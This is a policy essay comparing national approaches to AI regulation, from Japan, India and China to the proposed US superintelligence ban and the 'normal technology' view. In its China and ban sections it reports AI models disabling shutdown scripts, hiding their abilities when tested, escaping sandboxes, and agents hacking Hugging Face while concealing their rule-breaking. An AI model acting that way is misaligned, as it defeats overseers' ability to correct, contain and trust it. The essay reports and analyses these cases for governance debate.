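Japan did pass a law, but wrote it to encourage AI. Its parliament approved the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the Act took full effect that September. It set up a strategy headquarters of all ministers, led by the prime minister, to write a national plan for AI. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures. Officials can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, then give guidance and advice. A company that ignores them faces no fine under the Act, though older laws on crime, privacy and copyright still apply.

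Japan's drafters wanted to use existing laws and voluntary guidelines wherever these were adequate, and to add new rules only where they were not. They also worried about the economy, because Japanese people and companies were using AI less than those in other rich countries. Japan's AI safety institute, founded in February 2024, writes guidance on testing.

This approach had an early test in January 2026, when Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from making sexualised images of people without their consent. X tightened Grok's rules that month. But regulators elsewhere were also investigating, including Britain's Ofcom, which can impose large fines, so we can learn little from the episode about what a Japanese request can achieve alone. Cooperation probably works best with domestic companies that deal with the same ministries for decades, but most developers of the most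 capable models are foreign.

India's government took much the same view in the AI governance guidelines it published in November 2025. The guidelines recommended relying on existing laws for now, filling gaps as officials find them, and setting up an AI safety institute to do the technical work. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint".

### Does waiting make control harder?

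David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, thinks Britain has already been through this with social media, where years of harm and inaction were followed by calls for a ban. She wants a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on human embryology in the 1980s. The first baby conceived by IVF was born in 1978, Warnock's committee reported in 1984, and Parliament passed a law in 1990 that still governs the field. Waiting can therefore produce a good law, but few clinics worked in the field, and embryology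 did not change much while Parliament deliberated.

AI gives legislators less time. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every eight months, as AISI estimated, then in the 28 months between the King's Speech of 2024 and Burnham's announcement it would have grown by a factor of:

2^(28 ÷ 8) ≈ 11

This number supports both sides, because it shows how much the danger can grow while a government waits and how badly a detailed rule from 2024 might fit the models of 2026.

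People who favour waiting reply that an early law can be as hard to correct as an entrenched technology. Companies build compliance departments around it, regulators defend it, and legislators have little time to reopen it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act came before ChatGPT and included no duties for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them during negotiations. Even postponing some of the Act's other rules took eight months. Lord Harper complained that the British had talked about their Online Safety Act for seven years.

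The Online Safety Act also shows how a government can correct a law. Narayan told the committee that officials had found some AI chatbots fell outside the Act's scope, and that the government was seeking powers in another bill to cover them. The fix was quick because a law and a regulator already existed. If Britain had waited until it understood chatbots, it would have had to create both first.

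This was also an example of learning by government, but the learning has been patchy, and a policy of learning before legislating is hard to defend if nobody is responsible for collecting the lessons. In 2023, a parliamentary committee asked for a full review of gaps in AI regulation. When Onwurah asked about it in 2026, Narayan said he had not seen any such review and could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps at all.

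Collingridge himself recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. That favours a short law requiring developers to let AISI test their models and to report serious incidents over detailed rules about how to build a model, which may soon be out of date. Such a law would be fairly easy to amend, and it would still be useful if experts were wrong about which danger matters most. Above all, it would protect the government's ability to learn, which Britain nearly lost in September because that ability depended on other people's permission.

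## The view that the state should direct AI's development: China

China's leaders want companies to compete to put AI in every part of the economy, within limits the state sets. They don't accept that a country has to choose between speed and safety. Xi Jinping stated the principle in 2014 when he said that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) traces these words into later law.

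### The government's case

In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan that aims for more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. The latest Five-Year Plan also makes the use of AI a main strategy for development, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). There is plenty of competition within the plan, and *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a count of nearly 1,000 Chinese large language models.

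China's fullest official statement on AI safety is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online speech. The committee calls AI innovation the first task, and preventing risk the starting point and goal of governance. It wants officials to tolerate mistakes in new products, test the products in supervised "sandboxes", and act promptly when one threatens the public, national security or human survival. It believes that dealing with risks early protects the industry's growth.

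One difficulty is that "security" covers very different kinds of risk. TC260's list of inherent AI safety risks includes both models that deceive their testers and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips.

### What the law requires

In *AI Policy in China*, a talk for the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, Ng sorts Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Almost everything Chinese officials have written about catastrophe is in the voluntary layers.

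The main binding text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. According to a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, providers must keep output in line with "socialist core values", secure their data sources, protect privacy and handle complaints. The final text is narrower than the draft and leaves out research and tools that a company doesn't offer to the public. Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* examines this change.

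A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and registration before it opens, which in practice means nearly every public chatbot. Registration works roughly as follows:

1. The company samples its training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks and puts a sample of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.
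3. The company sends its results to the provincial branch of the CAC, which runs tests of its own.
4. The national CAC makes the final decision and publishes the names of registered services.

The 31 risks include subversion of the state, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy, but not loss of control. The pass mark also suits content risks much better than catastrophic ones, because it lets a chatbot give bad answers to one test question in ten. That failure rate is embarrassing for ordinary answers, but it would be unacceptable for instructions on making a pathogen.

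Registration is still the closest any government described so far has come to putting formal licensing into law. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) describes it as a release gate. Officials could add tests for hacking or biological weapons to the standard without a new statute. But the requirement applies only when a service opens to the public, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering. Internal use is also the weakest point of the EU's law.

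Other binding rules are further from long-run risk:

- Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Platforms have to check for them.
- The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new article on AI. It commits the state to supporting research, data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethics rules, risk monitoring and supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* treats it as a policy signal with no new binding duties for developers.
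- A rule on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft had required a human to take over in emergencies such as a user's suicidal thoughts, but the final version imposed a softer duty, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

Courts also constrain AI providers somewhat. Under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, someone harmed by generative AI software must show that the provider was at fault. According to official commentary, the provider's duty of care increases with the software's autonomy (Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*).

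Most of China's binding AI rules therefore concern content, data and social stability.

### What officials have written about loss of control

TC260 has published three editions of its framework, and the language has become more specific each time. In the first, from September 2024, the committee wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. A year later, Framework 2.0 added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence and adopted "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a principle. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), an expert commentary on the CAC's website connected that principle to human survival. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open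 models, and thought the framework might preview future standards.

By Framework 3.0, in September 2026, TC260 could cite cases of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of isolation and hacked real systems to improve their scores. The last case closely matches the intrusion at Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents. The committee also wrote that AI had begun to show signs of improving itself and called for research into shared rules on catastrophic risk.

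China's AI Safety Governance Framework does not bind companies. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said it was a benchmark that regulators might follow. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has avoided new binding law and works through yearly updates instead.

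The guidance is most likely to become firm requirements through standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a new standards group on AI safety first met in March 2026, and that its chair, Zhou Bowen, asked members to anticipate frontier risks. TC260's priorities for the year included standards for AI agents. A general AI law is further off, though a Foreign Ministry official said in August that China was speeding up its research into AI legislation, and legal experts have published their own drafts.

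| Instrument | Status | What it does about catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Requires permission for public services, with tests mostly about content |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Binding | Nothing directly |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Binding, but the AI article mainly commits the state | Promises better risk monitoring |
| National emergency plan (2025) | Instructions to officials | Includes AI safety among the emergencies they prepare for |
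| Safety Governance Framework (2024 to 2026) | Guidance | Describes loss of control and recommends precautions |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Guidance | Ask developers to be able to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour |
| Commitments by 17 companies | Voluntary | Promise safety precautions, coordinated by an industry alliance |

### Real policy or diplomatic language?

In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" might leave AI with aims that people never intended, and that humanity might not survive the result. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers took the warning as the journal's own view. The article didn't call for anyone to slow down.

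Those who think the concern is real can also cite statements by China's leaders. One of the country's seven top officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in early 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI thinks Beijing and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agree on more than people assume, although China rejected Amodei's proposal to pace development.

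Sceptics also have good evidence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely consider AI powerful but governable. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points to responsibilities scattered across many agencies and a lack of specialists who can evaluate frontier models. Some of the alarm is also about foreign models, as when the state security minister warned in September that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI hacking model endangered China's infrastructure.

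Schaefer offers a third reading in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, which is that tighter rules and a willingness to slow releases make sense for a government that expects the AI race to last a decade. On this view, Beijing can exercise some caution without believing that disaster is near.

This seems to be more than diplomacy, because a party journal that Chinese officials study would be an odd place for a message to foreigners. The leadership probably takes the risk seriously as a problem for later, and has not yet given up much growth to address it. The lack of binding duties also matters less in China than it would in America, since Chinese ministries can pressure companies without a statute. But pressure only helps if officials know which model to worry about, and the Asia Society's criticism on that point is hard to answer. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that neither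 Beijing nor Washington appeared ready for a real loss of control.

### Open weights

China's main AI companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which makes the two halves of Xi's formula hard to reconcile. In July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It ranked in the top three on one index and cost much less to run than its American competitors, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). According to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, such releases also help Chinese chipmakers and spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries.

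The drawback of open models is that officials cannot recall them once they are released. In August, Kimi K3 got around the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) had reported in July that analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent. Also in July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and that the options included barring public release (CNAS, 2026). Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not decided how to strike the balance.

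On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list and took comments until 15 November (MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026)). The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI (Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026)). It would also restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, but open releases would get automatic licences and models already published would be exempt (Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026)).

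One part, which took effect immediately, requires anyone transferring or licensing a listed technology abroad to first register the recipient, the purpose and the expected price. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to a state-media account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners can still use Chinese models online without any registration.

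The ministry's spokesperson said the AI controls would help keep AI under human control. That is probably part of the motive, but the same announcement covers 12 solar technologies, which don't raise that concern, so Beijing evidently also wants to keep valuable knowledge in China.

### Did any rule make Moonshot curb Kimi's hacking skills?

In late October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) placed the decision in the context of growing fears of AI-powered attacks. The company had removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from the simulated tasks the model practised on. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot said it did not want to publish open weights that extended the absolute limit of hacking ability.

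On a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtering cut the model's score from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement:

(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 0.17

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filtering could limit what the model learned in that training but could not remove what K3 had already learned. Moonshot also promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Once they are public, anyone with enough hardware can train the missing skills back in.

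No rule in force seems to have required the step. The tests for registering a chatbot don't measure hacking ability, and the Safety Governance Framework is only guidance. Chinese law forbids supplying tools made specifically for breaking into computers, but a general-purpose model is not such a tool. The October registration duty requires information but doesn't limit what a model can do.

The draft export ban is a more plausible influence. It was not yet in force, and it is unclear whether a general model that happens to write good exploits would count as malicious-code technology, but a company about to publish such a model would want to avoid the risk that it did. The draft appeared only about a week before Moonshot's announcement, which left very little time to retrain a model of this size, so Moonshot had probably decided earlier. But the Commerce Ministry said it had consulted major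 companies before publishing the draft (ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026)), so Moonshot may have known about it in advance.

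## The view that superintelligence should be banned or paused

Supporters of a ban doubt that anyone could control superintelligence under any government, whereas China's leaders assume that the state can keep AI under control while companies compete to develop it. Supporters want a law forbidding superintelligence before anyone builds it, and many also want to pause work on the most advanced existing systems. No country has passed such a law.

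### The argument, and where critics leave it

The idea is older than ChatGPT. An encyclopedia entry, *Superintelligence ban*, traces it to debates early this century, when Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that self-improving AI could quickly outgrow human oversight. The argument now usually goes like this:

1. Nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control.
2. A single failure could be irreversible.
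3. Developers cannot stop alone, because their competitors would carry on.
4. The state must therefore forbid superintelligence until someone shows that it is safe.

Britain's AI Security Institute more or less agreed with the point about control in its November letter to the prime minister. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for over a decade, is among those who disagree. He expects engineers to make AI safe as they build it, as they did with jet engines.

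The argument that losing control of AI would be irreversible rests mostly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* describes a process that starts when a company has a model that does AI research better than its staff, which gives the company a strong reason to automate the research. Progress might then become too fast to control, and people could never regain control once they lost it. Critics who expect slower progress think early failures will be small enough to correct. The Trump administration's policy of dealing with each danger as it appears depends on these critics being right.

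Several heads of AI companies have suggested that they cannot stop alone. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar in February, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Companies that prefer voluntary safety frameworks implicitly reject this premise, since they ask the public to trust them to hold back when necessary. The premise also poses a problem for supporters of a national ban, because countries compete too, and a law in one country would meet only part of Hassabis's condition.

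Some people accept most of the premises behind a ban but still oppose one. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting years, and certainly needs an AI agency. He opposed a permanent ban by one country. Others would rather give officials the power to stop particular models, as the FRONTIER Act would.

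Marcus has found a gap. The argument supports a ban until somebody solves the control problem, but a permanent ban needs a further reason.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems that show early signs of it, and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules.

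Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed banning systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the introduced text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The text also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The newer wording is better because a system that only equals people is not superintelligent in the usual sense.

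The definition is still hard to apply. A model might beat the average person at most tasks and the best specialists at few, so a court would need to know which humans to compare it with. Whether the model qualifies also depends on how one divides mental work into "domains". No evaluator could safely run a full test of a model's ability to disempower humanity.

The bill would also ban systems that show warning signs of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, including inside a company.

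The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, which is also the EU's threshold. It would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024, took almost four times that much computation, so the pause would stop work even on systems well behind the current frontier.

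Full staffing is an odd condition for ending a pause, since few government departments ever achieve it. A president who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty, while one who disliked the pause could quickly fill them with people who would write weak rules. The length of the pause might therefore depend more on the president than on progress in safety research.

After the pause, a full licensing system would require companies to get a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. A company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar defended the system by saying that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

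Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which is serious because developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do. An executive who went ahead with a training run knowing it might produce a banned trait could arguably be guilty even if nobody wanted that result.

### Would the bill outlaw existing AI?

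Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that it would. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are a good test case. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

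| Precursor trait | Did these agents show it? |
| --- | --- |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Yes |
| Deceiving humans | Almost certainly, since they tried to conceal their cheating |
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Probably. The attack is not evidence of this, but the sponsors say today's models can automate such research |
| Modifying its own functions | Unclear. It depends on whether rewriting one's own tools counts |
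| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Unclear. The attack tells us nothing about it |

One trait is enough, so the criticism is correct for these agents. OpenAI would break the law merely by keeping them. A defence lawyer could argue that a trait counts only if it is strong enough that it "could lead to" superintelligence, but relying on that argument would be risky with a prison sentence at stake.

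The sponsors may not mind, since they cited the abilities of current models as a reason for the bill. But the list also covers systems that few people fear. Meta's Cicero, a 2022 program that played the board game Diplomacy, misled other players, and so had some capacity to deceive humans. And if most frontier models already show a banned trait, the permanent ban would cover most of the models subject to the temporary pause, leaving the new department few to charter.

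The bill needs a measurable threshold for each trait, such as completing a certain hacking task without help. Evaluators could test for that, although models that recognise tests would still be a problem.

### Support outside Congress

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly, and did not want anyone to take that gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

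The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

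The statement's conditions fit the argument better than the Sanders bill's permanent ban does. But the statement doesn't specify who would judge the consensus or what a prohibition would cover, which must have made it easier for Bannon and Rice to sign the same text. A legislator who signs takes a public position but isn't obliged to vote for any particular bill.

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has lobbied parliamentarians individually. Its staff email them, often without an introduction, brief those who agree to meet, and then ask them to sign a public statement. The group also encourages voters to write to parliamentarians. By May 2025 it had briefed more than 70 members of the British and devolved legislatures, and by that December its campaign had more than 100 parliamentary supporters.

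ControlAI's text warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but it welcomes specialised AI in science and medicine. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules on the most powerful systems. An MP could sign it and then vote for something like the EU's AI Act instead of a ban. The number of signatories is therefore good evidence that many British politicians are worried, but not that they all support prohibition.

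ControlAI's own leaders want more than the statement requests. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act before another warning shot. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that bills to ban superintelligence had appeared in both countries by September 2026. Prime Minister Burnham's proposals in November did not include a ban.

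### What a ban would cost

Opponents object that a ban would delay cures and cheaper goods. Supporters reply that they would leave specialised AI alone, and Casar said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. This only partly answers the objection, because scientists also use general-purpose models, and the pause would stop companies from improving the largest ones.

A rough calculation shows what the two sides would have to believe. Suppose a five-year pause lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8.3 billion people alive, the expected saving is:

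1% × 8.3 billion = 83 million lives, or about 17 million for each year of delay

About 60 million people die each year. The pause would therefore cause more deaths than it prevented only if the delayed AI would have prevented more than a quarter of all deaths, which seems very unlikely within five years. But if the pause lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, preventing 3% of deaths would be enough, and a few large medical advances might do that. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting. That case also depends largely on whether researchers would use the time to make AI safer and whether developers elsewhere would stop.

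Critics also object that a ban would concentrate power. The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, treats the bill as an excuse for more government control. Sanders answers that power is already concentrated, and that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" should not write their own rules. He has a point, since whoever controlled a superintelligence would be more powerful than any regulator.

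A ban would be harder to apply to the government itself. The sponsors' summary forbids any "person or entity" from building superintelligence, but American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. Unless the law plainly covered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, the country's most secretive developers, they might be the only ones still allowed to build superintelligence.

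A domestic pause also raises concerns about foreign rivals. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill would direct the new department to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement.

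### How officials could enforce it

The most practical way to enforce a ban is through large computing sites. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of advanced chips in buildings that use as much power as a city, and few companies make the chips. Enforcement might work like this:

1. Chipmakers and cloud companies report who buys or rents chips in large quantities.
2. Officials compare the reports with power contracts and satellite images to find sites that nobody declared.
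3. Inspectors examine a site's records to see which models it has trained and with how much computation.
4. If a run has no permission, officials order the operator to stop it, and can prosecute.

In March 2026 Sanders also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. It has not passed either. Even if it did, companies could keep training models in their existing data centres.

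Inspections would work fairly well against the leading American companies. Their sites are known, and they employ thousands of people who could report a violation. They would work much less well against a small, patient group. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and training typically achieves about 40% of the maximum. With 1,000 of these chips, reaching the bill's threshold would take:

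10^25 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

Such a site would use roughly as much electricity as a thousand American homes, so it could fit in an ordinary warehouse. To find it, officials would need good records of chip sales, which are hard to keep because chips are resold.

The precursor traits are even harder to police this way, because they are abilities, and inspecting a computing site does not show what a model can do. A developer could add a banned ability to an existing model with relatively little further training. Anyone who had downloaded a capable open model would already have such a model, and a Chinese laboratory could publish another. For now, the companies closest to superintelligence are also the easiest to inspect, so a domestic ban could probably delay superintelligence for some time, but the delay would shrink as the amount of computation needed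 falls.

### A narrower ban?

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Only the president can formally declare one (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*), so the speech had no legal effect. Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He plans to try again in January, when Democrats will control the Senate. Many Democrats prefer testing and liability to a ban, and they would still need Republican votes.

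Casar has suggested a smaller step, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). In early November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Casar posted "Ban RSI" the next day. He later called for a "skinny bill" on the subject, which he thought Republicans might support. Senator Hickenlooper, a more moderate Democrat, has raised a similar idea.

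When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to his bill with Sanders. Reason found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The closest it comes to a definition is the precursor trait of automating or greatly accelerating AI research. If the skinny bill copied that wording, it could outlaw the coding tools that AI companies use every day.

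A better rule might require a person to approve each new model's design and training plan before training starts. It would let companies keep their tools and give inspectors something to check, though inspectors could confirm only that someone had signed the plan. If AI had done most of the research, the person signing might not understand the plan.

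## The view that policy should follow present harms, not predicted catastrophe

The case for banning superintelligence rests on predictions, and two very different groups think governments should give those predictions much less weight. Vice President JD Vance and his allies, who mostly want fewer rules, say that talk of catastrophe leads to rules that slow useful technology and protect big companies. Many civil-rights and consumer advocates say it draws attention away from people whom AI has already harmed, and they want more rules to address those harms.

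### Vance in Paris

Vance said at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four aims: to make American AI the world's standard, avoid excessive regulation, remove ideological bias from AI, and make the technology good for workers. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times (2025)).

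The best version of Vance's argument concerns who is harmed by a mistaken rule. A safety rule burdens companies immediately, especially small ones without compliance departments, while its benefits depend on a prediction. Large companies may therefore gain from frightening legislators, and Vance said officials should ask whom a rule would help when a big incumbent requests it. Delaying a medicine by five years also harms people, though nobody can name them. Vance did accept that not all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

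The point about incumbents is a weaker objection to the frontier AI laws that California and New York have since passed, because those laws' main duties apply only to large developers.

Vance's side doesn't consistently favour rules on present harms either. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, which made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. But in his December order against state AI laws, he singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the kind of rule civil-rights advocates want.

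### The advocates' case

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Advocates who agree point out that present harms have victims who can testify and causes that investigators can trace. Legislators can also check afterwards whether a rule worked.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a tool made by the medical software company Epic to predict which hospital patients had sepsis. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting the disease from the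 treatment. Rules that apply only above a compute threshold would not cover tools like this, which need very little computation.

The advocates also object to unequal political power. Heads of AI companies can get a meeting with a minister to discuss extinction, while a patient or job applicant whom an algorithm misjudged usually can't. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends this argument to poorer countries, where disinformation is already causing harm, and accuses wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

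*Big bang, low bar* gives the usual reply that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how a government should divide its attention.

People in both groups suspect that companies talk about extinction for commercial reasons. Alexander (2026) answers in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the leaders of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but sincere warnings can still lead to rules that favour incumbents or crowd out other work.

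### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor fit neither group neatly. They support a good deal of regulation but think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that adoption is slow. A better model changes little until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old, but the distinction between trying a tool and depending on it still matters. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to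 be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which would give regulators time to deal with each use.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of AI without solving the problem of giving it good aims, mainly by preventing it from gaining power. Those who fear superintelligence generally doubt that anyone could do this with a very capable system, so they try to make sure it would use its power well. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, a hospital or bank would give an AI system access only to what its task required, monitor what it did, keep its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Many organisations and regulators would do this in their own fields, so control would not depend on one laboratory getting everything right.

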